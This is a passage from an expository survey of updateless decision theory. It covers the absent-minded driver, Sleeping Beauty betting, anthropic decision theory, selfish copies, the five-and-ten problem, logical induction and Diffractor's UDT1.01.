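Even with the weights on worlds fixed, an agent still has to decide how to count the people inside each world, some of whom may be copies of the agent. A world program can call S several times with the same input X, either because someone duplicates the agent or because the agent forgets something and ends up in the same state of mind twice. S returns the same output every time, so when the agent scores an output Y, it works out how the program would run if all of these calls returned Y.

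Under UDT, an agent in this position doesn't need to know which instance it is, because the instances can't respond differently to the same input. In *Another attempt to explain UDT*, Slepnev advises the agent to act as though there were no fact about which copy it is: "You're all your copies at once." An outside observer could still point to one copy and say which room it is in. If the agent sees its room number, its input changes, and it chooses an output for the new input.

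### The absent-minded driver

The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced a problem of this kind in 1997, and Dai discussed it in *the absent minded driver* (2009). A driver comes to a junction, X, where he can exit for a payoff of 0 or continue to a second junction, Y. At Y he can exit for a payoff of 4 or continue for a payoff of 1. The junctions look the same, and he can't remember whether he has already passed one.

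If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. He can do better by choosing at random. Let p be the probability that he continues at a junction. He exits at Y with probability p(1 − p) and passes both junctions with probability p², so:

EU(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

The derivative, 4 − 6p, is zero at p = 2/3, where the expected payoff is 8/3 − 4/3 = 4/3. A UDT agent does this calculation, because the world program calls S at both junctions and the agent considers the result of the whole trip. (Dai gives S a random string as part of its input, and S returns "exit" on a third of the strings.)

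The trouble starts if the driver reaches a junction and asks where he is. Let α be his credence that he is at X. Continuing with probability p then seems to be worth:

α × (4p − 3p²) + (1 − α) × (4 − 3p)

A driver who follows the plan reaches X on every trip and Y on two-thirds of them, so three-fifths of the junctions he comes to are X. With α at 0.6, the expression is highest at p = 1/3, so he abandons the plan. But he will reason the same way at both junctions, and a driver who continues with probability 1/3 gets a payoff of only 1 on average.

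He has overlooked that α depends on p. Replacing α with 1/(1 + p) turns the expression into (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p), which is highest at about p = 0.53. That gives an average payoff of about 1.28, still below 4/3. A comment under Dai's post explains that this calculation double counts, because a trip through both junctions involves two decisions but pays only once. Every trip that pays anything goes through both, so 8p − 6p² is twice the true expected payoff. Dividing by 1 + p, the average number of junctions per trip, then favours shorter trips for no good reason.

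Milano and Perea defend 0.53 for a driver who sees an exit and updates on it. They argue that any other choice leaves him open to a series of bets that he is sure to lose. A defender of UDT can reply that offering bets at the junctions changes the problem. The world program would then have to include the bets, and a bet that the driver accepts at every junction would count twice on the longer trips. That may change the best p, but the original problem has no such bets.

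The game theorists Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry had already proposed another way to reason at a junction. Their driver chooses only what to do at this junction and takes his behaviour at the other one as given. If he continues with probability q here and p there, his expected payoff is:

α × q × (4 − 3p) + (1 − α) × (4 − 3q)

With α = 1/(1 + p), the expected payoff changes with q at a rate of (4 − 6p)/(1 + p). The rate is zero at p = 2/3, so a driver who follows the original plan has no reason to depart from it.

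Dai points out that this method can allow several choices when only one of them is the best plan. It also fails if the driver can't randomise, because whichever choice he expects to make, he prefers the other. If he expects to continue at the other junction, he considers X and Y equally likely, so he prefers exiting, which is worth 2 on average, to continuing, which is worth 1. If he expects to exit, he must be at X, so he prefers to continue and get 4 at the next exit. A UDT agent compares 1 for always continuing with 0 for always exiting, and continues.

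Some readers found UDT's solution unsatisfying because it never uses the probability of being at X. One of them later argued that no such probability exists, because on some trips the driver is at both junctions, so "I am at X and not at Y" is neither simply true nor false of the trip. This would justify leaving the probability out, but when a driver looks at the road and wonders where he is, his question seems to have an answer.

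### Sleeping Beauty's ticket

Philosophers have argued about that sort of question for decades, mostly through a problem called Sleeping Beauty. An experimenter puts Beauty to sleep on Sunday and tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she wakes on Monday only. If it lands tails, she wakes on Monday, takes a drug that erases her memory of waking, and wakes again on Tuesday. When she wakes, she doesn't know what day it is or how the coin landed. How confident should she be that it landed heads?

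"Halfers" say 1/2, because she knew on Sunday that she would wake, so waking tells her nothing new. "Thirders" say 1/3, because she could be in any of three situations (Monday after heads, Monday after tails, Tuesday after tails), she can't tell them apart, and only one follows heads. Repeating the experiment doesn't settle the matter. In 1,000 runs, about 500 of the tosses land heads, but only about 500 of the roughly 1,500 awakenings follow heads.

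To turn this into a decision, suppose that each time Beauty wakes she can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed heads. What is the most she should pay? The program calls S once if the coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, always with the same input. If S returns "buy" at a price of x dollars, she gains 1 − x on heads and loses x on each of two days on tails. Suppose her utility adds up the gains from every awakening:

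EU(buy) = 0.5 × (1 − x) + 0.5 × (−2x) = 0.5 − 1.5x

This is positive if x is below 1/3. Now suppose that her utility is the average gain per awakening in each world. On tails the average is −x, so:

EU(buy) = 0.5 × (1 − x) + 0.5 × (−x) = 0.5 − x

This is positive if x is below 1/2. At a price of 40 cents, the Beauty who adds expects to lose 10 cents by buying, and the one who averages expects to gain 10 cents. Both give heads a weight of 1/2 throughout, and neither assigns a probability to its being Monday. The one who adds bets at the thirder's odds and the one who averages bets at the halfer's odds because their preferences differ.

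In Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, a further point helps to explain why people's bets could not settle the dispute about probability. Beauty's price also depends on whether she counts the purchases that her other awakenings will make. If she adds up gains, the most she will pay is:

| Credence in heads on waking | Counts only this purchase, as under CDT | Counts every purchase, as under EDT |
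|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/5 |

A price of 1/3 could come from a halfer who follows EDT or from a thirder who follows CDT. The price of 1/5 repeats the driver's double counting, since the second awakening after tails increases both Beauty's confidence in tails and the amount she expects to lose if the coin landed tails.

Sometimes the details of the story make one preference more natural. If Beauty has one bank account and wants to spend the money after the experiment, her losses add up whether or not she remembers them, and 1/3 is the right price. Averaging makes more sense if each awakening is a separate life and she cares how well a typical one goes. But neither calculation helps a Beauty who is offered no ticket and only wonders how the coin landed.

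### Anthropic decision theory

Armstrong developed this approach into a general method, which he calls anthropic decision theory (ADT) and describes as the anthropic version of UDT. ("Anthropic" reasoning takes account of the fact that the reasoner exists to do it.) He uses only the ordinary probabilities of worlds, such as 1/2 for heads, and derives decisions for identical copies from three principles:

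- An agent can commit her future self to a decision, unless that self has forgotten the commitment or has different preferences.
- If two problems present identical agents with the same choices, consequences and probabilities, it doesn't matter how each problem came about.
- If two problems have the same set-up, the same possible combinations of decisions and the same utilities for each agent, the agents should decide alike in both.

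On Sunday, an unselfish Beauty can work out what she wants her later selves to pay, and under the first principle she can commit them to it. The second principle applies when nobody exists on Sunday and the experimenter creates one or two people after the coin toss. Only selfish agents need the third principle. A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) could object to it because it treats the copies' decisions as linked, even though neither decision causes the other.

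Selfish agents are harder to deal with because one first has to decide what a selfish person cares about. Armstrong imagines two women who are identical except for their names, Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. Heads creates one of them, chosen at random, and tails creates both. The worlds then have weights of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. For a ticket that pays $1 on heads and costs x, Beauty's utilities are:

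| What Beauty cares about | Heads, only Beauty exists | Heads, only Snow White exists | Tails, both exist | Fair price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total gains | 1 − x | 1 − x | −2x | 1/3 |
| Average gains | 1 − x | 1 − x | −x | 1/2 |
| Herself, as this physical person | 1 − x | 0 | −x | 1/3 |
| Herself, as anyone with her psychology if only one exists | 1 − x | 1 − x | −x | 1/2 |

Armstrong's own ticket pays on tails, so his prices are 2/3 and 1/2. An agent who puts all her winnings towards a single cause chooses as though she cared about total gains. The two selfish agents disagree about whether Beauty loses anything if an identical woman exists instead of her. Armstrong concludes that selfishness is "not a stable concept", because an agent who could change her definition of it would have a motive to do so.

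If Beauty averages over everyone she cares about, her fair price depends on how many people outside the experiment she includes. With n such people, the price is (2 + n)/(4 + 3n), which is 1/2 when n is 0, about 0.35 when n is 10, and approaches 1/3 as n grows. Halfers' probabilities similarly depend on which group of observers they count themselves as belonging to, and a larger group moves these probabilities towards the thirder's answer.

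Armstrong also extends the method to agents who aren't identical. He defines a linking as a restriction on which combinations of decisions the agents could reach, and calls it self-confirming if believing it leads them to make it true. Suppose two similar players in a prisoner's dilemma both believe they will choose alike. Each then cooperates, so they do choose alike. If both believe they will choose differently, each defects in the hope of exploiting the other, and the belief turns out false. An ADT agent accepts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same, then maximises expected utility on that basis. Armstrong doesn't claim that this is the ideal theory for agents who differ, partly because they still need a fair way to divide their gains.

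The philosopher Nick Bostrom's case of the Presumptuous Philosopher shows how much an agent's bets can depend on its preferences. Physicists are about to test whether the universe contains a trillion observers or a trillion trillion trillion, and they have no theoretical reason to favour either number. A philosopher who reasons like a thirder tells them the test is unnecessary, because he is sure enough of the larger universe to bet on it at odds of a trillion trillion to one. Suppose philosophers like him make up the same fraction of the observers in either universe. If he cares about their total gains, he can accept those odds without believing that the larger universe is more likely, because a trillion trillion times as many of them would win the bet in the larger universe as would lose it in the smaller one. If he cares about their average gain, he should bet as if the two universes were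 equally likely.

### Copies who want the same thing

Beauty's price was debatable because her awakenings could gain or lose separately. In *SUDT* (2014), Benja Fallenstein considers a case where all the copies want the same thing. Omega makes a million copies of you and tosses a coin with a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing heads. If it lands heads, all the copies wake in green rooms. If it lands tails, one wakes in a green room and the rest in red ones. Omega asks everyone in a green room how the coin landed. Humanity flourishes if they are right and dies out if they are wrong.

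If you wake in a green room and update as a thirder would, the odds for heads are about 1,000 to 1. If you also assume that the other copies will answer as you do, you say "heads". But then humanity survives only if the coin lands heads, which happens once in 1,000 tosses. A UDT agent says "tails" and saves humanity 99.9% of the time.

One commenter objected that updating did not cause the problem, because you share responsibility for the answer with the other people in green rooms. This does fix the calculation, because if you count yourself as one-millionth responsible after heads and fully responsible after tails, the million-to-one advantage that updating gave to heads disappears. But you have to make this adjustment separately, whereas UDT gets the same answer from the world program alone.

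Another commenter asked about an agent who doesn't care about worlds he isn't in. Fallenstein answered that such preferences belong in the utility function. But Dai wrote in the same discussion that UDT is incompatible with selfishness, and that he was no longer certain it handled Counterfactual Mugging correctly.

### Wanting the money for this copy

Dai's worry arises because UDT's utility function takes only execution histories as input. A history can record that the person in room 1 receives $100, but not that *I* receive $100, because nothing in it marks one of the world's inhabitants as me. A preference that refers to oneself, to here or to now is called an indexical value.

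Suppose someone copies Ann overnight. One copy wakes in room 1 and the other in room 2, and each can see her room number. The copy in room 1 gets $100 in history A, and the copy in room 2 gets it in history B. Each copy wants the money for herself, so the first prefers A and the second prefers B. If both follow UDT with the utility function that Ann had, they must rank A and B the same way, so they cannot both have these preferences. Armstrong compares selfish copies to two nationalists who both believe in "my country, right or wrong" but want different things, because "my country" refers to a different place for each.

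Selfish preferences also change when a person's position does. Suppose Ann knows, the evening before she is copied, that the copy in room 1 will choose between taking $100 for herself and giving $200 to the copy in room 2. Both copies will be her future selves, so Ann wants the copy in room 1 to give the $200. In the morning, that copy wants to take the $100. She has learned nothing that Ann didn't expect, since Ann knew that somebody would wake in room 1. Her preference has changed because "me" now refers to only one of the two people it covered the night before. Dai's original version of this example, in a comment under his 2011 post on selfishness, uses units of pleasure instead of dollars.

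If Ann could rewrite her values that evening, she would make her copies care about each other. Selfish values like hers are therefore not reflectively consistent, meaning that an agent who has them and can change them would want to do so. UDT doesn't help her, because it removes conflicts between plans and later choices only if the agent's utility function stays the same.

The conflict is smaller if neither copy knows her room number and both have the same choice. If both give, each gets $200, and if both keep, each gets $100. Their decisions must match, so even completely selfish copies do better by giving. The conflict returns when a copy learns enough about her position to gain at the other's expense.

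*Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, a post on Wolfgang Schwarz's blog, suggests that, in general, planning and acting should agree if the agent updates her beliefs in the standard way, knows that she will choose rationally, and keeps the same "uncentred" desires, which concern only how the world is and not where she is in it. The absent-minded driver does not meet the condition on beliefs, and Ann does not meet the one on desires.

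### Three designs for a selfish agent

In *Where do selfish values come from?* (2011), Dai tried to explain how an agent could be selfish at all. He described three designs:

| Design | What the agent values | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Perceptions | Its own stream of inputs | Not reflectively consistent |
| 2. Fixed description | The welfare of whoever fits a detailed description of the agent, stored in it from the start | People aren't born with such a description |
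| 3. Narrowing concern | Everyone at first, then only those who have made the same observations as the agent | Not reflectively consistent |

AIXI, a theoretical agent that predicts its inputs by considering every possible program and tries to maximise the reward it receives, is an example of the first design. For the third design, suppose an agent cares about both of its future copies, and one wakes in a red room and the other in a blue one. The copy that sees red stops caring about the copy that sees blue. According to Dai, both designs refuse to pay in Counterfactual Mugging.

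The second design fits easily into UDT, because "the person matching this description is well off" is a fact about a history. One commenter suggested that people could get the same effect with something like a pointer instead of a detailed description. A number stored in a computer's memory can mark a position in a file, and the same number picks out different data on another computer. A brain might similarly refer to "the person whose brain this is". This explains how a newborn could be selfish without knowing anything about herself. But it doesn't help Ann, because copying her also copies the pointer, and each copy's pointer then refers to a different person.

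Dai thought that people might have the first or third design, or might have started with one of them and then changed themselves into the second. An AI with the third design would judge its values by its current decision theory and so fix them in their present form. People instead ask what is right, a way of judging themselves that Dai called mysterious. A person might decide that letting observations narrow her concern was a mistake, and try to restore her earlier values. If she restored the values she had before her first observation, she would no longer be selfish. Dai didn't know whether people should freeze their values, rewind them, or keep an inconsistent decision theory because they value being the kind of agent that has one. He concluded that selfishness may raise as many difficult philosophical problems as altruism.

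It is also unclear whether a selfish agent would change itself. In the discussion under *SUDT*, Dai suggested that it might keep its values because it thinks selfish agents are worth having, or because it fears it would not exist if selfish agents routinely changed themselves. It would also have less reason to change if agents with conflicting preferences had a good way to cooperate. Another participant doubted that the first motive was coherent, because at the time of copying the agent would have to care more about its copies having a certain decision rule than about everything those copies could gain or lose.

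### Whether UDT has answered these questions

Dai returned to both problems in 2023 in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*. He wrote that UDT only appears to solve the problem of indexical values, because the form of its utility function assumes that the agent has none. People seem to have such values, and Dai has suggested elsewhere that this is one reason UDT's advice in cases like Bomb looks bizarre to many people. He is unsure whether indexical values are justified, and thinks they are probably irrelevant or undesirable in an AI.

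Kosoy replied that people should treat selfishness between copies as a failure of rationality. She argued that committing beforehand to care about one's copies always makes sense, so an agent that hasn't done so has made a mistake. She compared such selfishness to the impatience of someone who plans to save next month and then spends the money when the month comes. In both cases, versions of the same person disagree, and a rational agent should be able to settle the disagreement by negotiating with itself. In her theory, an agent may care only about its own observations, but if several copies exist, they value one another equally.

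This is good advice for Ann on the evening before. It is less persuasive for the copy in room 1, who already exists and made no commitment. Saying that she would have made one repeats the planning argument, and here her preferences have changed as well as her information. Anyone who thinks she should still act on her earlier preferences has to explain why they should override her current ones.

Dai raised a separate doubt about anthropics in the 2023 post. Puzzles about observers and copies were his original reason for thinking in an updateless direction. Under UDT, seemingly rival methods of anthropic reasoning turn out to be different preferences, which he wrote "seems to sidestep the problem". He asked whether this is correct and, if so, where the preferences are supposed to come from. When a reader asked why it might be wrong, Dai said he knew of no good reasons. But he would not count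 the problem as solved until somebody showed either which preferences are right or that there is no fact about which are right. He added that people don't have a great record of solving ethical problems.

The caring interpretation of the weights on worlds left a similar gap, but this one is harder to ignore. Many people can say roughly how they feel about simple and complicated worlds, or can at least put off the question. Beauty has to name a price each time she wakes, and she may never have had a view about whether to add or average over lives she can't remember. If she chooses to add only because 1/3 seems to her the right probability of heads, then her preference depends on a belief that UDT has not explained.

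## Uncertainty about mathematics and about what a choice implies

Beauty can name a price for her ticket because she can compare what would happen if she bought at every awakening with what would happen if she never bought. Every score in UDT depends on a comparison like this. Dai left the comparison to the mathematical intuition M, which estimates what would follow if S returned a given output. An agent with good values and sensible weights will still choose badly if M's estimates are bad.

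### Supposing that S returns something else

S is a fixed program, so it returns only one output for each input. If it returns "one box" in Newcomb's problem, the statement "S returns 'both boxes'" is mathematically false, like "17 × 24 = 409". UDT still has to estimate what the agent would get by taking both boxes, so its calculation treats some logically impossible worlds as possible.

Neither logic nor probability theory directly settles what would follow from an act the agent will not perform. In logic, a contradiction implies every statement, so if the agent provably takes only one box, assuming that it takes both implies that it gets a million dollars and also that it gets nothing. In probability theory, the probability of B given A is the probability of A and B together divided by the probability of A. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an accurate enough description of a deterministic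 agent gives a probability of 0 to every act except the one it will perform, so probabilities conditional on any other act are 0/0, which is undefined.

One can avoid giving any action zero probability by making the agent slightly unsure what it will do. Soares and Fallenstein find this unsatisfactory, and imagine an agent that takes the best action only if cosmic rays hit it. Suppose that the agent takes $5 when it could have $10, unless a cosmic ray has damaged its circuits, and that repairs cost $8. It estimates that it will have $2 left if it takes the $10, so it prefers the $5. This estimate is accurate, because the agent needs repairs whenever it takes the $10, but it doesn't show what an undamaged agent would gain by taking the $10.

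Another approach is to draw a diagram of what depends on what, with one point standing for the agent's algorithm. We change the output at that point and follow the arrows. Suppose an opponent in a prisoner's dilemma copies the agent's move 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. The diagram needs two arrows to the opponent, one from the agent's algorithm and one from a source of randomness. Nobody has a general method for drawing such diagrams. Such a method would have to recognise the algorithm when it is written in another programming language, and trace its influence on people who have only a rough idea of how the agent thinks.

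Functional decision theory relies on these diagrams. LessWrong's entry on UDT quotes Soares as recalling that Dai preferred to start from probabilities expressing uncertainty about logic, and then condition on the agent's output. An agent can have such uncertainty about itself because it is still working out what to do. It also knows something about its behaviour, just as a person knows she is unlikely to walk into a wall.

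### The five-and-ten problem

An agent of Slepnev's design can't act on a false proof that an action pays too well, because taking the action would refute the proof. But a false conditional can also make an action look worse than it is. The agent then avoids the action, and nothing ever refutes the conditional. The standard example is the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent may take either $5 or $10. Consider this agent:

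```
def world():
    return agent()

def agent():
    search for a proof of a statement of the form
        "if agent() returns 5, world() returns x, and
         if agent() returns 10, world() returns y"
    if the search finds one with x > y:
        return 5
    return 10
```

The rule looks sensible because the agent takes the $10 unless it can prove that the $5 is better. Let P be the statement "if agent() returns 5, world() returns 5, and if agent() returns 10, world() returns 0".

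1. Suppose that there is a proof of P and the agent's search finds it.
2. P has x = 5 and y = 0, so the agent returns 5.
3. World() then returns 5, so the first half of P is true. Agent() does not return 10, so the second half has a false "if" part and counts as true in logic. P is therefore true.
4. This reasoning uses only the code of the two programs, so one can carry it out within arithmetic. Arithmetic therefore proves "if P is provable, then P is true".
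5. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic also proves P.
6. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, covers any formal system that includes enough arithmetic. If the system proves "if P is provable, then P is true", then it proves P. One might expect a reliable system to prove that conditional for every statement, but it can do so only for statements that it proves anyway. (If the agent's search has a maximum length, step 5 needs a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length, which holds when the limit is high enough.)

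The proof is valid, and P is true because the agent does take the $5. The mistake is using "if agent() returns 10, world() returns 0" to predict what the agent would get by taking the $10.

### Searching for proofs in a safer order

Slepnev's own agent takes the $10. It collects every proof it can find before choosing, including the short proof that taking $10 brings $10, and then picks the largest amount. Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of UDT that avoids the trap by searching in a particular order. It considers the outcomes from best to worst and, for each one, checks each policy for a proof in Peano Arithmetic that the policy leads to that outcome. It adopts the first policy for which it finds such a proof.

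In the five-and-ten problem, the agent first looks for a proof that some action brings $10. Arithmetic cannot prove that taking the $5 brings $10, because the agent would then take the $5 and get $5, making the proved statement false. Arithmetic can prove that taking the $10 brings $10, so the agent takes the $10 without checking whether doing so might bring nothing.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen showed in 2014 that the argument that Slepnev's agent won't act on false proofs also applies here. If Peano Arithmetic is consistent, the procedure reliably finds the best policy for which it can prove an outcome.

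This result assumes that the procedure has a halting oracle to determine whether a proof exists, so no computer could run the procedure. It also assumes that a proof exists. In a world with real chance events, there may be no policy that provably leads to any particular outcome. Proofs may also be missing when other agents are searching for proofs about what UDT will do.

The argument also applies only to an agent that evaluates its own options. Soares and Fallenstein apply the procedure to a program that always returns "Low", where the policies High, Medium and Low would yield outcomes of 3, 2 and 1. One can prove in arithmetic that this program never returns "Medium", and therefore that if it returned "Medium", the outcome would be 3. The procedure may therefore name Medium as the best policy. They ask whether such a program has options, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it would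 count as an agent.

Benja Fallenstein and others removed the need for an oracle in a simplified setting called modal UDT. They describe the agent and its world in provability logic, which adds a symbol for "it is provable that" to ordinary logic. The agent's formula and the world's formula can refer to each other, provided that the references that would make them circular concern only what is provable. Such a set of formulas has exactly one solution, and a computer can find it. LessWrong's entry lists an implementation that Fallenstein posted in February 2015.

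Fallenstein proved that modal UDT gets the best available outcome in any problem of this kind where the outcome provably depends only on the agent's action, as long as the agent has strong enough axioms. The extra axioms are that arithmetic is consistent, that arithmetic together with this first axiom is consistent, and so on. They help when a predictor in the problem also works by searching for proofs. No fixed set of axioms is enough for every problem, because for any such agent someone can design a problem that gives a bad outcome for the action the agent takes and a good outcome for any other. The setting also excludes chance, so modal UDT does not supply the probabilities that Dai's formula needs.

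Even when every proof is available, UDT can do badly against a less capable opponent. Soares and Fallenstein report a game that Slepnev described in 2011. A human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote, and otherwise both get nothing. The human has heard that UDT predicts people very well, so she writes 9. The agent simulates her, sees the 9 and writes 1. It would have done better if it had been unable to predict her and she had known this.

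### Prices for unproved statements

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant and four colleagues proposed a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements. They imagine a market in which traders buy and sell shares in statements. A share pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true, and its price serves as the statement's probability. Each trader is a program that runs reasonably fast. Over time, a slow but reliable process proves more and more theorems, and the market pays out on them.

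The prices must not allow any trader to make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. Suppose the market kept charging 60 cents for "this digit of pi is even" for a long run of distant digits. About half of those digits are even, so a trader who sold one share in each would earn about 10 cents per digit on average, and her profits would grow without end. The price must therefore approach 50 cents if no fast program can predict the distant digits.

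The logical induction criterion is a weaker form of the rule against Dutch books. An ordinary Dutch book argument requires credences that nobody can exploit even once, which only someone who knew all of logic could have. A logical inductor, meaning any procedure that satisfies the criterion, may lose money to a trader for a while but not forever. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer can run such a procedure. They also proved that its probabilities become logically consistent in the limit, that it learns patterns in the outputs of programs before anyone proves them, and that it comes to treat its future probabilities as more reliable than its present ones.

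These guarantees concern the long run, so they allow an unreasonable price for any one statement on any one day. This matters to an agent with a single important decision to make. The guarantees also don't cover actions the agent never takes, which is where UDT most needs help. Traders who disagree about what such an action would bring have no result to settle their bets, so the market can keep pricing the action as a disaster. In the five-and-ten problem, a logical inductor avoids the proof because it doesn't act on proofs alone, but it can still undervalue the $10 with nothing to correct the error.

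*Universal Inductors* adapts the method to an agent that does not update on mathematics. The market receives no theorems, and its prices define a probability distribution over infinite bit strings. An agent could use this distribution as a prior and keep it however much it later proves. This raises the question of whether an agent should ignore what it has proved.

### Counterfactual Mugging with a digit of pi

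In *UDT1.01 Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs* (2024), the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor replaces Omega's coin with a digit of pi. Before it knew whether the trillionth digit was even or odd, Omega committed to ask the agent for $10 if the digit was even, and to give the agent $100 if the digit was odd and the agent would have paid had it been even. Omega now announces that the digit is even and asks for the $10.

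If the agent had never calculated the digit, it would have considered even and odd equally likely:

| Response to "even" | If the digit is even | If the digit is odd | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | −$10 | $100 | 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 100 = 45 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | 0 |

The numbers look like those for the coin but come from a different part of the formula. With the coin, there were two programs, P("heads") and P("tails"), and their weights were part of the utility function U. Here there is only one program, since every program that calculates the digit correctly gets the same answer. Each 1/2 is M's probability for one of two histories of that program.

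Although UDT doesn't reweight programs, whether the agent should pay still depends on how M treats what the agent has learned about the digit. Suppose the agent calculates that the digit is even. If M uses everything the agent now knows, it gives "odd" a probability of 0, paying scores −10, and the agent keeps its money. If M uses only what the agent knew before the calculation, paying still scores 45. In McAllister's statement of UDT1, M takes the input X, which includes the agent's memory of the calculation, but the formula doesn't specify how M should use X. UDT1.1 leaves X out of its scores, but an agent could still calculate the digit while working out which policy is best.

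The planning argument again supports paying. Before doing the calculation, an agent that expected this offer would have wanted to commit to paying. If it pays only for digits it has not yet worked out, it will do worse at such problems as it gets better at mathematics, and might wish it were less capable. Diffractor gives a second case, in which a small agent will cooperate with a powerful one only if it can see that the powerful one decides by quick and simple reasoning, so a powerful agent that fully simulates its partner loses that cooperation. Simulating the other player also hurts the UDT agent in the game where the human wrote 9. If the agent had settled on 5 without simulating her, and she had known this, her best number would have been 5.

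It also seems natural to care about both cases beforehand. A person who has not calculated the digit might pay a penny to protect her family in case it is even, and another in case it is odd, although she knows one of the cases is impossible.

One argument against paying is that the world with the odd digit was never possible. Tails is consistent with everything we know about coins and physics, even after the coin lands heads. An odd trillionth digit contradicts the definition of pi, and a contradiction implies every statement. Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic fail when we suppose that an algorithm returns something it doesn't, and how that failure affects other statements. The same questions arise when we suppose that the digit is odd. In a discussion under Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), one participant expected that if the digit were odd, people who investigated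 it would eventually find that it was odd. So in the imagined world, every correct calculation of the digit must give a different result, while 2 + 2 still equals 4.

People can imagine such a world only because they stop reasoning before they reach the contradiction. Someone who has calculated the digit has reached it, unlike someone who has seen the coin land. But this difference does not clearly justify refusing to pay, because the agent knew from the start that one of the two cases was incoherent and would still have wanted to commit to paying.

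Few people would pay Omega whichever digit of pi it asked about. If Omega tells the same story about the third digit, which is 4, Diffractor thinks the agent might as well keep its money. To decide when the agent should pay, Diffractor proposes consulting its early beliefs, but letting the early agent think for a time proportional to the length of the question. The number of the trillionth digit takes about 12 figures to write and that of the quadrillionth about 15, so the early agent gets only a quarter more time for a digit a thousand times further along. It can't calculate either digit in that time, so the later agent pays. If Omega bets on whether 206,892,346 is even, the early agent can see the answer at once, so the later agent refuses.

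Diffractor accepts the rule's odd consequence that the agent's choice can depend on how Omega phrases the offer, even when the digit and the payments are the same. Suppose that Omega specifies the billionth digit by saying "one plus one plus one" and so on for several months. The agent has time to calculate the digit while it listens, so it keeps its money.

One reader objected that the amount of calculation is irrelevant, and that the agent should pay if it trusts that Omega had not calculated the digit beforehand and really would have paid. Both conditions matter, because if Omega already knew that the digit was even, it was never going to pay anyone. But an honest Omega that had not calculated the third digit could make the same offer about that digit, and by the reader's test, the agent should then pay.

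### UDT1.01

The post on pi is part of Diffractor's attempt to turn UDT into something a computer might run. The general problem is far too large for that. In *UDT1.01 The Story So Far*, the world may respond in any way to the agent's whole policy, so a description of the world must give the probability of each observation after every history and for every policy. With two actions and ten yes-or-no observations, that takes more than 10^311 numbers. Diffractor argues that a UDT1.1 agent only seems to do without data, because its designers have put all these numbers into the problem description without explaining where they came from.

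UDT1.01 therefore assumes that if the agent becomes slightly more likely to take some action in one situation, the chances of observations elsewhere change roughly in proportion. This simplification reduces the description to about two million numbers in the example. *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* reduces it to about two thousand by having the agent's earlier self estimate only how much each later action adds to its expected utility. The earlier self might believe that a policy of never revealing secrets generally helps, without knowing in which situations it does. The algorithm looks only for a policy that no small change would improve, so it can repeat UDT1's mistake in the coin problem.

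When the agent's opinions about consequences change as it thinks, it has to decide whose opinions to use. UDT1.01 divides the effects of an action by where they occur:

| Effect of the action | Whose beliefs the agent uses |
|---|---|
| On what happens later | Its own present beliefs |
| On whether it got into this situation | Those of the past self that expected the action to affect it |
| On what happens in other branches | Those of its latest past self that did not know which branch it would be in |

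For the digit of pi, under the last row, the agent returns to the beliefs it held before it learned the answer. Diffractor considers and rejects the idea of consulting the agent's self in the other branch. For mathematics, there may be no such self, since there is no objective fact about what the agent would believe if the digits of pi were different. That self also never had the power to commit the agent to anything.

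The full calculation also includes a term that corrects for mistakes the earlier self expects the later self to make. None of these terms is absolute, so a promise that made sense when one life was at stake need not bind the agent when the whole world is at stake.

The agent leaves most decisions to its later self because that self will know more. Suppose the agent must choose between two actions, and further thought will show each to be worth either 0 or 10, independently and with equal probability. If it chooses now, it expects 5. If it thinks first, it can pick a 10 unless both turn out to be 0, so it expects 7.5. Diffractor reports that logical inductors come to prefer thinking longer for this reason, but only under assumptions in which "all the interesting philosophy is hiding". The most doubtful assumption is that committing to an action now is worth no more than the value the agent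 expects its later self to assign to that action. This assumption fails against an opponent who can see a commitment but is not clever enough to predict what the agent would do later. It also fails if the agent expects its later self to misjudge the consequences.

The earlier self must also be able to answer questions that it never considered. An ordinary logical inductor can't do this, because its price for one statement may depend on its prices for all the others, and on any given day it has considered only a limited number of them. Diffractor's solution uses a hotel with infinitely many floors, where statements of length n live on floor n. A trader starts on the ground floor and carries money up, betting along the way. On each floor it may use only prices from that floor and the floors below, on that day or earlier ones. Finding the price of a statement therefore requires solving only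 finitely many finite problems. A trader also can't overspend, because it can bet only the money that it brought up or left on that floor the day before.

This construction shows how an early state of the market can have a price for any later statement, but not that the price will be sensible. Diffractor writes that the method "probably" handles the digit of pi correctly but was not enough to connect a logical inductor to UDT1.01. Diffractor adds that efforts to make the combination behave well got stuck on technical details. The page for the *UDT1.01* series outlines ten posts, with an algorithm in the eighth, but lists only the first five.

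### Wyeth's objection to consistency about mathematics

Besides doubting which worlds the mathematical multiverse should include, Cole Wyeth objects to being updateless about mathematics. In *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, he describes the Bayesian theory of belief as a set of demands for consistency. He accepts these demands in ordinary cases, partly because he expects people with reasonable priors to end up agreeing. He argues that UDT takes consistency so far that it conflicts with learning, because the agent keeps judging its policies by beliefs it has since corrected.

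According to Wyeth, an agent would need commitments that apply backwards in time because a real agent can't think of all its commitments at the start. UDT is therefore partly a theory for agents with limited computing power, which are uncertain about mathematics as well as about the world. Wyeth says that an agent that also keeps its early mathematical beliefs may follow a stupid strategy forever because it was once wrong about mathematics, and that he would not build a robot that way.

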